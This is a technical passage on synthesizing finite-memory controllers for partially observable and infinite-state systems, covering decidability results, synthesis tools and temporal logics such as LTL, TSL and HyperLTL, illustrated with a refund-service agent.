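Two hidden states therefore produce infinitely many beliefs. As Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) observe in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, a controller with finite memory generally can't track the belief exactly. Often it doesn't have to. If the agent should call a colleague on standby as soon as the belief falls below 10%, it should call at the fourth silent step, when the belief is 1/17. A controller with four memory states can count to four and so act exactly like an agent that calculates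 the belief.

### A robot that sees only colors

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the hidden state is a robot's position on a grid four cells wide and three cells high. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row and must never enter a bad cell or leave the grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot sees only the color of its cell, and all four cells of the middle row are gray.

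Above the right end of this row is a blue cell. Once the robot has reached the right end, it can stay safe forever by moving up whenever it sees gray and down whenever it sees blue. To get there, it has to make three moves through cells that look the same, so it must count. A controller with four memory nodes does this:

| Memory node | What it stands for | Action on gray | Action on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
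| 1 (start) | no move to the right tried yet | right, go to 2 | does not occur |
| 2 | one move tried | right, go to 3 | does not occur |
| 3 | two moves tried | right, go to 4 | does not occur |
| 4 | three moves tried | up, stay in 4 | down, stay in 4 |

The nodes count attempts, because the robot can't tell whether a move has succeeded. After three attempts, the robot is in the fourth cell with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, in the third with probability 0.243, in the second with probability 0.027 and still in the first with probability 0.001. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore give the controller a safety probability of 0.729. Once the robot is moving up and down in the last column, a failed move no longer matters, because the color of the cell shows what to do next.

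Counting further would make things worse, because a fourth move to the right would take the robot off the grid with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.656. The robot sees gray whether a move succeeds or fails, so more memory can't reveal a failed move either, and the missing probability is due to poor observation.

### What an algorithm can decide

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can solve the general problem. Given a POMDP and a threshold, it is undecidable whether some policy stays safe with a probability above the threshold. Other questions have better answers. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, sorted them by the type of requirement and by the memory a policy may use:

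| Question | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can a good event recur forever (GF) with probability 1? | decidable in exponential time | decidable in exponential time |
| Can a condition hold from some step on (FG) with probability 1? | undecidable | decidable in exponential time |
| Can a general parity condition, the form to which every LTL formula reduces, hold with probability 1? | undecidable | decidable in exponential time |
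| Can the requirement hold with a probability above a given threshold between 0 and 1? | undecidable | undecidable |

The exponential running time is unavoidable in the worst case, since the decidable problems are EXPTIME-complete. The questions about thresholds stay undecidable even in a coarse form. No algorithm can always tell whether an agent that sees nothing has a plan that succeeds with probability at least 99% or has only plans that succeed with probability at most 1%, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

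The two columns differ because some requirements need unlimited memory, as a variant of the supervisor example shows. In this variant, calling the standby colleague settles a request, but the call is a false alarm if the supervisor was at work. The agent must settle every request and cause only finitely many false alarms. An agent that waits for n silent steps before calling about the nth request meets both requirements with probability 1. Its nth request leads to a false alarm with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so over infinitely many requests it causes only half a false alarm on average.

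No finite-state controller can do the same. If a deterministic controller with N memory states stays silent for more than N steps, it has repeated a memory state and will wait forever, which leaves the request unsettled if the supervisor is away. It must therefore call within N silent steps, so each request causes a false alarm with probability at least 1/2ᴺ⁺¹, and over infinitely many requests the false alarms never stop. For the controller with four memory states, this lower bound is one request in 32.

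Chatterjee and colleagues argue that finite memory is the relevant case in practice because only finite-memory controllers can be built. They also show that if any finite-memory policy meets a parity condition with probability 1, then one with at most 2^(3·d·|S|) memory states does, where |S| is the number of states and d the number of colors. With 8 states and 3 colors, that is 2⁷², or nearly 5 · 10²¹. The bound guarantees that a search can end, but the resulting controller may be too large for anyone to read, and some POMDPs do need exponentially many memory states.

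Remembering which states are possible, without their probabilities, is enough to make an event recur with probability 1, but not always enough to make a condition hold from some step on. For the second kind of requirement, Chatterjee and colleagues constructed a POMDP in which a finite-state controller succeeds but no policy based only on the set of possible states does. Another practical advantage of questions about probability 1 is that small errors in the model's transition probabilities do not change the answer.

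### Finite memory comes close to the best possible safety

Threshold problems are undecidable, but Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy stays safe with a probability above α, then some finite-state controller does too. The proof divides beliefs into a set W, from which some policy can stay safe with probability 1, and all others.

1. **Inside W, finite memory is enough.** A run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, and any such finite run has a positive probability. Staying safe with probability 1 therefore means avoiding bad states in every possible run, as if an adversary chose the outcomes. In this game the exact probabilities don't matter, and the controller needs at most exponentially many memory states.
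2. **Outside W, safety can't last.** Whatever the policy, the agent reaches a bad state within |S| steps with at least some fixed probability η. The probability of surviving k such stretches without entering W is at most (1 − η)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero.
3. **So the agent has to enter W early.** A policy that stays safe with a probability above α must enter W with a probability above α. The probability of doing so within d steps approaches this value as d grows, so some finite d is enough. The controller remembers its complete history for d steps, copies the policy during that time, and switches to the finite-memory strategy when it enters W.

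In the grid example, the robot enters W when it sees the blue cell, because seeing that cell means it has reached the last column.

A program could therefore raise the number of memory states step by step, as in bounded synthesis, and it would eventually find a controller that exceeds the threshold if any policy does. If none does, the program would run forever, because it can't calculate a size at which to stop. Such a calculation would make the threshold problem decidable.

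Fixing the number of memory states in advance avoids this difficulty, because there are only finitely many deterministic controllers of a given size. Finding the best of them is still NP-complete, as Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) note in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*. If the controller may make random choices, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

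Kutay and colleagues calculate how much accuracy an agent loses when it has too little memory. In their example, an object moves around a circle of K positions. At each step a sensor reports either the object's position or only its latest movement, and the agent earns a point for naming the position. With K memory states, the agent can add up the movements and is always right. If M divides K and the sensor never fails, the best possible controller with M memory states is right in a fraction M/K of the steps in which it sees only a movement. For a circle of 16 positions, 8 memory states give 50% and 4 give 25%.

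They also prove a general lower bound on the loss, which is the product of three factors: how much loss a wrong action causes, how often the agent reaches a belief where the choice matters, and how much of the information about the right choice is missing from both its memory and its current observation. If one of these factors is small, an agent needs little memory even when the hidden state space is large. The bound also explains why keeping the last few observations, a common way to give an agent memory, can be wasteful. For example, a window of ten observations loses a refund request after ten steps, but a single bit can record indefinitely that the request was made.

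### Searching for a small controller

The number of possible controllers grows very fast with memory. With 4 actions and 6 observations, a deterministic controller with k memory nodes has a table of 6k entries, each with 4k possible values, so there are (4k)^(6k) possible controllers. That is 4,096 controllers with one node, about 69 billion with two and more than 10¹⁹ with three.

The tool PAYNT, which Andriushchenko and colleagues extended to POMDPs, discards large sets of controllers at once. It temporarily allows the agent to act differently in states that look the same. The model checker Storm can solve this easier problem quickly, and no real controller in the set can do better than its solution. Then there are three cases:

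- If even this solution misses the target, PAYNT discards the whole set.
- If the solution happens to take the same action in all states that look the same, it is a real controller, and the best in the set.
- Otherwise, PAYNT finds the observation where the conflict between actions matters most, splits the set according to the action chosen there, and examines the parts separately.

When a set contains no good controller, PAYNT adds memory only where an observation causes a conflict. In a slippery maze of eleven cells, for example, two cells look alike, but the robot should go right from one and left from the other. No controller without memory is certain to reach the target. PAYNT adds a second memory node for this observation and then for another. In the third round, it finds a controller that needs 7.17 steps on average, and more memory can't improve it.

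On a hallway benchmark, an older method based on integer programming needed 3,345 seconds and 14 additional memory nodes to reach an average of 15.1 steps. On a slightly different version of the model, PAYNT took 156 seconds to find a three-node controller that needs 14.9 steps. PAYNT does worse when there are many observations. In a benchmark in which a rover collects rocks, its best controller took 42 steps, while a method that explores beliefs found one that takes 20.

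Storm's belief method starts from the initial belief, calculates the beliefs that can follow, and stops at some depth. Beyond that depth, it assumes the agent follows a simple policy whose value it can calculate. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines this method with PAYNT in a solver called SAYNT, which Hudák and colleagues later used as the baseline for Lexpop. The two methods take turns. PAYNT's controller provides a better policy for the beliefs where the exploration stops, and the actions the belief method selects determine where PAYNT searches first.

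Two small examples show why the combination helps. In the first, an agent that always takes the same action reaches its target in 4 steps on average, and PAYNT finds this policy in under a second. The belief method explores 1,000 beliefs and gets an average of about 4.1 steps. In the second, the best controller has three nodes, and PAYNT searches about 20 billion candidates using only 545 model-checking queries. It finds the best controller at query 105, or at query 23 with guidance from the belief method.

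On a larger benchmark called Lanes+, where fewer steps are better, Storm alone reached 18,870 steps and PAYNT alone 8,223. Storm reached 6,471 when it used PAYNT's controller, and the full loop found the optimum of 4,805. However, the best controllers were often large. SAYNT produces one controller from each method, and size here means the number of entries needed to store a controller's actions and memory updates:

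| Benchmark | Better is | Belief-based value | Belief-based size | Search-based value | Search-based size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ | lower | 4,805 | 8,100 | 6,591 | 34 |
| Hallway | lower | 12.55 | 2,000 | 15.46 | 86 |
| Query-s3 | higher | 511.32 | 7,700 | 509.49 | 26 |
| Drone-8-2 | higher | 0.96 | 237,000 | 0.90 | 6,400 |
| Refuel-20 | higher | 0.24 | 1,500 | 0.20 | 362 |

In Query-s3, a controller with 26 entries, few enough for a person to read, loses less than half a percent of the value. In Hallway, the smaller controller takes 23% more steps. For the drone, even the smaller controller is too big to read. How well a readable controller works therefore depends heavily on the task, and a designer has to run the search to find out.

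The number of memory nodes an agent needs also depends on which observations the controller can use when it updates its memory. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in which a two-node controller reaches its goal in 12 steps on average if the update can use both the current observation and the next one. If the update can't use the next observation, the best two-node controller averages 14 steps, and a controller needs at least four nodes to reach the goal in 12.

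A newer method, presented in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), couples the search more tightly with the model checker. A constraint solver fixes some of a policy's choices, and the model checker Storm calculates the best value that the remaining choices could still achieve. If this value is too low, the solver excludes every policy that shares the fixed choices. The method can require one policy to work in several environments, and it can restrict the policy's form, for example by limiting its size as a decision tree. It can also prove that no tree of a given size is good enough.

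### Learning a controller from a planner

PAYNT has trouble when the task needs many memory nodes. Chakraborty and colleagues built CPLUS for such cases. It adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton by asking questions about it. In CPLUS, a planner called DESPOT simulates a sample of possible futures to propose a promising next action for any history, and Storm checks the result.

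CPLUS records the planner's actions in a table. Each row stands for a history of observations, and each column for a way the observations might continue. Histories whose rows are identical share a memory state. For the robot on the grid, CPLUS proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the planner what to do at the start, and the answer is to go right. From this it builds a controller with one memory node that always goes right on gray.
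2. Storm checks whether this controller stays safe with a probability above 0.7. It doesn't, and Storm returns a counterexample, a run of four moves to the right that leaves the grid with probability 0.656.
3. CPLUS compares this run with the planner's choices and finds that they differ at the fourth step, where the planner would go up. It adds a longer continuation to the table as a new column.
4. The new column separates histories that looked the same before, and CPLUS builds a new controller from the extended table.

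If the continuation consists of three more gray observations, the planner's choices are these:

| Gray cells seen so far | Next three actions if the robot keeps seeing gray |
|---|---|
| none | right, right, right |
| one | right, right, up |
| two | right, up, up |
| three or more | up, up, up |

The four different rows become the four memory nodes of the controller described earlier, and Storm confirms that it meets the threshold.

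The planner gives no guarantee, so only the final check proves the controller correct, as when a language model proposes a circuit. CPLUS always finishes if the planner's choices follow some finite-state controller that exceeds the threshold by a margin. Otherwise it may run forever or give up. DESPOT maximizes a discounted reward, which only approximates the probability of staying safe. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, so a failure 50 steps ahead counted about 8% as much as an immediate one. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may hurt results on tasks with longer horizons.

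They gave each tool ten minutes per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Required probability | CPLUS memory nodes | CPLUS time | PAYNT memory nodes | PAYNT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 0.8 | 14 | 8 s | 1 | 0.01 s |
| Hallway | 0.99 | 25 | 78 s | 5 | 1.4 s |
| Hallway, 50 steps right, then down | 0.99 | 53 | 139 s | no solution | – |
| Five cards, one removed | 0.5 | 118 | 45 s | no solution | – |
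| Four cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | 356 | 225 s | no solution | – |
| Five cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | no solution | – | no solution | – |

In the card games, the agent draws cards at random and has to guess which one is missing or duplicated. To find a missing card, it has to remember which cards have appeared, and the number of possible sets doubles with each card added to the deck. The refund agent that tracked separately approved orders had the same problem.

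PAYNT is faster than CPLUS and returns much smaller controllers when small ones exist. On random grids with holes, PAYNT almost always found a controller with a single memory node in about a hundredth of a second, while CPLUS found none for any of the five largest grids at a threshold of 0.5. CPLUS does better when the task needs dozens of memory nodes, but its controllers can be larger than necessary. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced DESPOT with a policy that Storm had calculated in advance, the controller for the five cards shrank from 118 nodes to 47, and the one for the four cards from 356 to 108. They recommend running several tools side by side. CPLUS also slows down when there are many observations, so it is no better suited than Lexpop to an agent that reads free text.

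### Planning for full temporal logic

CPLUS handles safety directly and treats "reach a goal" as "reach it within a fixed number of steps". Requirements such as "visit the charging station again and again" need full LTL. Planners usually turn them into rewards, which is risky when states are hidden. Suppose a refund agent should pay honest customers and refuse fraudsters but cannot tell them apart. For either type of customer, one action is certain to satisfy the rules. A planner that therefore gives both types full reward would calculate a success probability of 1, although no single action is right for both.

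Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, call this the common policy issue and build a planner that avoids it. For events that have to recur, whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 depends only on which states it considers possible. There are finitely many sets of possible states, and a program can identify the winning ones, from which a single policy succeeds with probability 1 whatever the true state is. The planner's reward for a belief is the largest probability that the belief assigns to any one winning set. Adding the probabilities of several winning sets would bring the error back, because each set may need a different policy.

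In a small test, the agent had to avoid two states forever and keep returning to at least one of two others. The planner steered it until its belief put probability 0.8 on a winning set, then switched to the policy for that set, so the agent met the requirement with a probability of at least 0.8. An earlier method that rewards states individually calculated a success probability of 1 for the same task, but its policy always failed. Controllers with a single memory state also had no chance of success.

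The method is sound but can't be complete. Since no algorithm can decide for every LTL formula whether some policy satisfies it with probability 1, a method that always stops and never promises too much must overlook some policies that would succeed. On larger problems the planner's search is a tighter limit. Zhou and colleagues tested grids on which the robot has to avoid traps and reach a goal, either once or again and again:

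| Grid | Probability of success, reach the goal once | Probability of success, reach it again and again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.689 | 0.726 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.272 | 0.308 |
| 120 × 120 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

In every row, the probability in the middle column is lower than the one on the right. The best achievable probabilities can't be ordered that way, because a robot that reaches the goal repeatedly also reaches it once. Zhou and colleagues explain that the single-visit task has a larger automaton, which makes the search harder. The figures therefore reflect the planner's limits more than what is possible. A third requirement, "whenever the robot reaches goal 2, it must later reach goal 1", scored 1.000 at every size, but a robot can satisfy it by staying away from goal 2 and the traps forever.

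The largest test had 43,200 states after being combined with the automaton. Calculating the rewards and planning each took about 190 seconds. The resulting planner runs 30,000 simulations before each move and, unlike PAYNT or CPLUS, doesn't produce a table that a person could read.

### Hidden inputs without probabilities

Hidden information is much easier to handle when the environment may do anything, as in reactive synthesis. The agent then only has to track which states are possible, and a finite automaton has finitely many sets of states. Probabilities cause the undecidability in POMDPs because the belief can take infinitely many values, and whether a threshold is met may depend on any of them.

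Kupferman and Vardi showed in the 1990s that LTL synthesis with hidden inputs still takes doubly exponential time, as it does when the controller sees everything. A synthesis tool can take the nondeterministic automaton for the negated specification, which accepts all runs that violate the specification, and delete the hidden inputs from its transitions. The automaton then accepts a sequence of visible inputs and outputs whenever some choice of hidden inputs would make it a violation, and the controller must avoid every such sequence. Deleting inputs adds no states to the automaton, so the worst-case time for the remaining steps, making it deterministic and solving the game, does not increase. Bounded synthesis needs only an extra constraint that the controller react identically to inputs that differ only in their hidden part.

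A tool using this method would report that the refund service needs both of its inputs. If the agent can't see approvals, then whenever it pays, the environment can withhold approval at that step and grant it at every other step. If the agent can't see requests, it can't know whether a payment would break the open-request rule. In both cases an agent that never pays breaks the duty to pay, so no controller works, however much memory it has. The designer has to give the agent another source of information.

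### Teams of agents

The refund service can also be split between two agents, a front desk that sees the requests and a cashier that sees the approvals and makes the payments. If they can't communicate, the cashier can't learn of requests, so no pair of controllers meets the specification. If the front desk passes on every request in the step it arrives, the cashier can run the two-state controller and meet the specification.

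Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that LTL synthesis is undecidable for two components that each receive inputs the other can't see, so no algorithm can always tell whether such a pair can meet a given specification. The proof makes the components simulate a Turing machine. Private inputs signal when each component must write out the machine's next configuration (its tape contents and head state). The specification requires both components to begin with the correct starting configuration. When they have written the same number of configurations, their latest ones must match, and when one component is a step ahead, its latest configuration must be the correct successor of the other's. Neither component can observe how far the other has advanced, so they can guarantee meeting these rules only by simulating the machine correctly. The specification also requires the machine to halt eventually.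 Some pair of components therefore meets the specification exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

The problem becomes decidable again if the agents can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees, though the computation required can still grow by another exponential with each agent. A designer can also fix the number of memory states for each agent, which leaves finitely many teams to search. The simplest remedy is a shared record that every agent reads before it acts. If all agents see the same inputs, their team is equivalent to a single controller whose outputs they divide.

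Pnueli and Rosner's result concerns finding a team, but ordinary model checking can still test a given one. Three agents with five memory states each multiply the number of environment states by at most 125. If the agents are language models, the refund guard still enforces the two safety rules whatever they know or tell each other, provided that it sees both requests and approvals. Whether customers get their money still depends on the front desk telling the cashier about them.

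## Requirements that standard temporal logic cannot express

Every refund rule so far has been an LTL formula about a single run, built from a few yes-or-no facts. Ordinary shop policies often can't be written this way. A shop may have a weekly payment day, owe a separate payment for each request, or promise to treat all customers alike. Richer logics can state such rules, but some of them require more computation for synthesis and checking, and for others no general algorithm exists.

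### Counting days

LTL cannot express the rule that an agent may pay only on Fridays if no input shows the weekday. Suppose each step is a day, the service opens on a Friday, and a request and an approval are present every day. If the agent pays exactly once, n days after opening, the rule allows the payment exactly when n is a multiple of 7. But Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that an LTL formula with k next operators has the same truth value on all such runs with n greater than k. Each next operator looks one day further ahead, and an until operator can require something to hold up to an event but can't count the days in between.

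A finite automaton can count the days with seven states arranged in a circle. A property is ω-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that have it. Every LTL property is ω-regular, but some ω-regular properties, such as the Friday rule, cannot be expressed in LTL. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) states that finite-trace LTL can express exactly what star-free regular expressions can. These expressions have no operator for repeating a pattern, so they cannot describe a seven-day cycle that repeats indefinitely.

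One remedy is to let formulas introduce their own markers. Quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL) adds "there is a way to choose f" (∃f) and "for every way to choose f" (∀f) to LTL. With X⁷ standing for seven next operators, the Friday rule becomes

∃f. (f ∧ X ¬f ∧ … ∧ X⁶ ¬f ∧ G(f ↔ X⁷ f) ∧ G(p → f)).

The marker f is true only on the first day and every seventh day after it, and payments occur only on days when f is true. QPTL can express every ω-regular property (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*).

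Synthesis still works, because Büchi and Landweber's theorem covers all these properties. For the Friday rule, a tool can treat f as an extra output and use ordinary LTL synthesis. The controller now has to remember the weekday as well as whether a request is open, so its two memory states become fourteen. The designer also has to assume approvals on infinitely many Fridays, because GF a holds even if the supervisor approves only on Tuesdays, and then no controller can pay anyone. In general the blowup can be much larger. QPTL is as expressive as the logic that Büchi and Landweber used, and formulas that alternate between ∃ and ∀ can need the same towers of exponentials.

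### Deadlines, totals and queues

LTL can express a deadline by nesting next operators, but the formula grows with the deadline. If a step lasts a minute, "within thirty days" needs about 43,200 nested operators. In metric temporal logic, the same requirement is F with a bound, F≤43200. But a controller that waits until the last moment still has to count the minutes, so the shorter notation can add another exponential to synthesis time. Alur and Henzinger showed in the early 1990s that over continuous time, even satisfiability is undecidable if formulas can require two events to be exactly one time unit apart.

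Running totals are similar. A controller that enforces a limit of $5,000 a day, counted in cents, needs 500,001 memory values for the total. That is far too many rows for a table, but the total fits in 19 bits and one line of code can update it.

Dogwood keeps such numbers in its history of calls, and ContrAgent, the guard by Xiao and colleagues, keeps them in counters outside its automaton. The automaton therefore doesn't represent how the comparisons it receives are related. An analysis that treated "at most five refunds so far" and "more than seven" as independent facts would consider runs in which both are true. To rule these out, ContrAgent adds the missing arithmetic as background formulas when it checks a set of rules for conflicts. Its test for the time since an event reads a clock and is outside the formal model.

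A rule that each request needs its own payment also requires counting. With a cap of N open requests, a controller needs N + 1 memory states, and without a cap no finite-state controller exists (see the section on memory). The uncapped rule is not even ω-regular, because no finite automaton can recognize the runs that follow it.

A very short program can still follow the rule. It keeps a number x, which starts at 0:

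1. If a request arrives, add 1 to x.
2. If approval is present and x is above 0, pay and subtract 1 from x.

The invariant is that x equals the number of unpaid requests, and both lines preserve it. If a customer has k requests ahead in the queue, each approval reduces k by one, so the customer's turn eventually comes as long as approvals continue. A person can check this proof in a minute, but a search through all states would never end.

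Algorithms can find such programs too, as long as there is only one counter. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* proves that for every parity game definable in monadic second-order logic over the natural numbers with their order, the winner is computable and a winning strategy is definable in the same logic. The uncapped refund queue is such a game because each position consists of a number and a few yes-or-no facts, and each move changes the number by at most one.

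### Data and arithmetic

A refund also has a recipient and an amount. LTL would need a separate proposition for every account to require that the money go to the account named in the request. Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues introduced TSL in the preprint *Temporal Stream Logic* (2017), which handles such rules with updates. The controller performs [saved ← accountOf(message)] when a request arrives and [transfer ← refundTo(saved)] when it pays at a later step. The rule holds whatever the two functions compute, so synthesis does not depend on the number of accounts.

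This independence makes synthesis undecidable. If a controller tests twice whether the same account is blocked, it must get the same answer both times, so the synthesis tool has to keep track of every value already tested. Repeated updates can produce endlessly many values, such as f(f(f(x))). Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues use this to encode Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether tiles, each with an upper and a lower word, can be laid out so that both rows spell the same text. No algorithm can decide this in general. They accept undecidability because earlier tools had failed on the systems they wanted to build. Their driving controller switches between only a few behaviors but processes data from more than 20 sensors, and including that data in the specification would make the state space far too large.

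TSL treats addition as an unknown function, so it can't express a limit on the total. LTL modulo theories replaces yes-or-no facts with statements from a mathematical theory, such as "the amount is below 500". Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories*, proved that realizability remains decidable for many theories if each statement compares only values from the same step. Their main example can be recast as a negotiation, in which at each step a customer claims x dollars and the agent offers y. After a claim below $2, the next offer must exceed $1. When the claim is at least $2, the offer must be lower than the claim. The method works like this:

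1. It replaces the comparisons x < 2, y > 1 and y < x with three yes-or-no variables, which have eight combinations.
2. For each possible claim, it works out which combinations the agent can bring about. In whole dollars there are three kinds of claim: at most $1, exactly $2, and $3 or more.
3. It adds a formula in which the environment chooses the kind of claim and the agent chooses among the combinations available for it.
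4. It passes the result to an ordinary LTL synthesis tool.

No agent can follow the rules in whole dollars, because after a claim of $0 the customer can claim $2, and the offer would have to lie strictly between $1 and $2. If fractions are allowed, the agent can offer $1.50 every time. Rodríguez and Sánchez list only two kinds of claim for whole numbers, overlooking that an offer of $2 lies between $1 and a claim of $3, but this doesn't change the verdict. In the simplest version of the method, the number of queries to a constraint solver grows doubly exponentially with the number of comparisons. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) uses the same logic for shields.

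A running total falls outside this result because it links the value at one step to the value at the next. *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2021) proves that synthesis is undecidable once a controller can update whole numbers. The proof uses two-counter machines, programs that can only increase a counter, decrease it, or jump if it is zero, yet can compute anything a Turing machine can. One variable holds the current line of the program and two hold the counters. The formula requires every step to carry out the current line and the program to eventually reach its end, so a controller exists exactly if the program halts. An agent that tracks unlimited open requests and an unlimited budget has the two counters the proof needs.

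Even checking whether a set of rules is consistent is impossible in general in Temporal Stream Logic (TSL). Finkbeiner, Heim and Passing (2021) showed in *Temporal Stream Logic modulo Theories* that no algorithm can confirm every satisfiable TSL formula, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsatisfiable ones. They also showed that no algorithm can confirm every unsatisfiable formula, even if it is allowed to run forever on satisfiable ones.

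Practical tools sometimes fail to finish, but Maderbacher and Bloem's tool can solve a small budget problem. The refund budget must stay between $0 and $9, and at each step the agent either pays out $1 or accepts a top-up of at most $4, whose size the shop chooses. The tool first lets the environment decide whether each comparison is true. The environment wins by setting both "the budget is below $0" and "the budget is above $9" to true. The tool rules out this impossible combination and searches again. After five such corrections, it has added a comparison that is not in the specification, "the budget is at least $1". The resulting controller has a single memory state. It pays if the budget is at least $1 and otherwise accepts a top-up.

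The range of the numbers hardly affects synthesis time with this method. In a variant of the task, synthesis took 1.3 seconds whether the upper limit was 100 or 100,000. The number of variables has a much larger effect. Synthesizing a controller that sorts three numbers by swapping neighbors took under four seconds, and one for four numbers took almost 19 minutes. The attempt with five timed out after 13 hours.

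The tool also fails on the seemingly trivial task of clearing a backlog of unknown size by handling one request per step. It learns the comparison "at least 1", then "at least 2", and so on forever. The backlog must reach zero because it falls by one at each step, and newer tools search for arguments of this kind. Such an argument lets a tool add backlogs of every size at once to the attractor, the set of states from which a player can force a visit to a target, instead of adding them one size at a time. This step is called acceleration.

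Heim and Dimitrova (2025), in *Issy*, combine this technique with a language in which designers can write part of a specification as formulas and part as a game. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (2026), also by Heim and Dimitrova, builds harder arguments from simpler ones. Suppose each request in the backlog comes with an unknown number of documents to check. Closing a request reduces the backlog, but the next request may bring more documents than the last one. The right argument compares the backlog first and the documents second: either the backlog falls, or it stays the same and the number of unchecked documents falls. Existing tools could not find this argument in a game with the same structure. Heim and Dimitrova ran six setups on 239 benchmarks from earlier papers, with 20 minutes for each:

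| Setup | Main technique | Benchmarks it could attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular acceleration | ranking arguments built from simpler ones | 239 | 195 |
| Issy | acceleration | 239 | 191 |
| Issy without acceleration | step-by-step attractor | 239 | 113 |
| MuVal | constraint solving | 239 | 84 |
| Syntheos | abstraction to LTL | 180 | 47 |
| sweap | abstraction to LTL | 206 | 20 |

The comparison within Issy is the most reliable, and in it acceleration accounts for 78 additional benchmarks. The figure for sweap probably understates what the tool can do, because sweap doesn't accept unlimited inputs and Heim and Dimitrova had to translate each one into several steps. Most of these runs only decided whether a controller exists. Producing one can take much longer, and on one of their new benchmarks it took 327 seconds instead of 26.

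### Comparing runs

"The customer's name must not affect the decision" needs no arithmetic, but LTL can't express it either. Let n be a yes-or-no fact about the name, such as whether it starts with a vowel. When a request and an approval arrive together, the refund rules let the controller pay at once or wait for the next approval. An agent that pays at once if n is true and waits otherwise meets all the refund rules on every run, even though the name affects its decision.

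No rule about single runs can exclude this unfair agent without also excluding fair ones. For any run, some agent makes the same payments at the same steps whatever its inputs, and so ignores the customer's name. A rule that accepts every agent that ignores the name must therefore accept every run, including those of the unfair agent. Inspecting sessions one by one fails for the same reason. A session in which a customer has to wait doesn't show what would have happened under another name.

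Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty in 2008 for requirements that compare several runs with each other. HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs: ∀π means "for every run π", ∃π means "for some run π", and p_π means that p holds in run π. The name rule becomes

∀π ∀π′. (p_π ↔ p_π′) W ((r_π ↔ ¬r_π′) ∨ (a_π ↔ ¬a_π′)).

Any two runs must have the same payments until they differ in a request or an approval. This requirement does not mention the name n, so two runs that differ only in n must have the same payments forever.

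*Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple test for whether a formula with only ∀ quantifiers can be expressed as a formula about single runs. If replacing all its run variables with a single one changes its meaning, no formula about single runs is equivalent to it. This replacement turns the name rule into the statement that each run has the same payments as itself. That statement is always true, whereas the original rule rejects the unfair agent, so the meaning changes.

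Checking a given controller is still easy. The model checker runs two copies of it with the same requests and approvals but independent values of n, and looks for a step at which only one copy pays. The unfair agent fails at the first step if a request and an approval are both present and n differs. Finkbeiner reports that, for formulas with only ∀ quantifiers, the check needs no more memory, relative to the size of the system, than an LTL check. Each switch between ∀ and ∃ adds an exponential. A rule such as "payments must not reveal that the shop has flagged a customer for fraud" needs one switch, because it requires that for every run there is another with the same payments and no flag.

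Synthesis is more restricted. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues sorted formulas by their quantifiers:

| Quantifiers | Refund example | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| ∃ only | in some run the agent hands a case to a human | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| any number of ∃, then one ∀ | the same, and the refund rules hold on every run | decidable in triply exponential time |
| ∀ only, with nested inputs | the refund rules hold, and payments do not depend on the name | decidable |
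| ∀ only, in general | payments depend only on approvals, and replies only on requests | undecidable |
| ∀, then ∃ | payments do not reveal a fraud flag | undecidable |

Inputs are nested if the outputs can be ordered so that each may depend on every input the previous one may depend on. The name rule meets this condition because it concerns only one output. When two outputs depend on separate inputs, the problem includes the case of the front desk and the cashier who can't communicate, which Pnueli and Rosner proved undecidable.

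*Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) points out that HyperLTL can express partial observability, which suggests a simpler way to enforce the name rule. If the controller never receives n, it can't depend on n, and synthesis with hidden inputs takes no longer in the worst case than ordinary LTL synthesis. Removing the name field isn't enough for a language model that reads messages, because the customer may sign the message or mention a relative. A guard can't correct the model's dependence on the name afterwards because it observes only the session that took place.

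For the undecidable cases, limiting the number of memory states again makes the search finite. *Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (2021) reports that bounded synthesis has solved small examples such as the dining cryptographers, in which three cryptographers want to find out whether one of them or the National Security Agency paid for their dinner, without revealing which of them it was. *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021) extends the approach to a version of QPTL with quantifiers over runs. One decidable fragment of this logic can express promptness, meaning that all requests share some deadline, even if the specification does not give its length.

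### Chance

"Pay at least 99% of requests within seven steps" is not an LTL requirement because an LTL formula is either true or false on a run, and the rule concerns how likely different runs are. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator for this. The formula

P≥1 [G(r → P≥0.99 [F≤6 p])]

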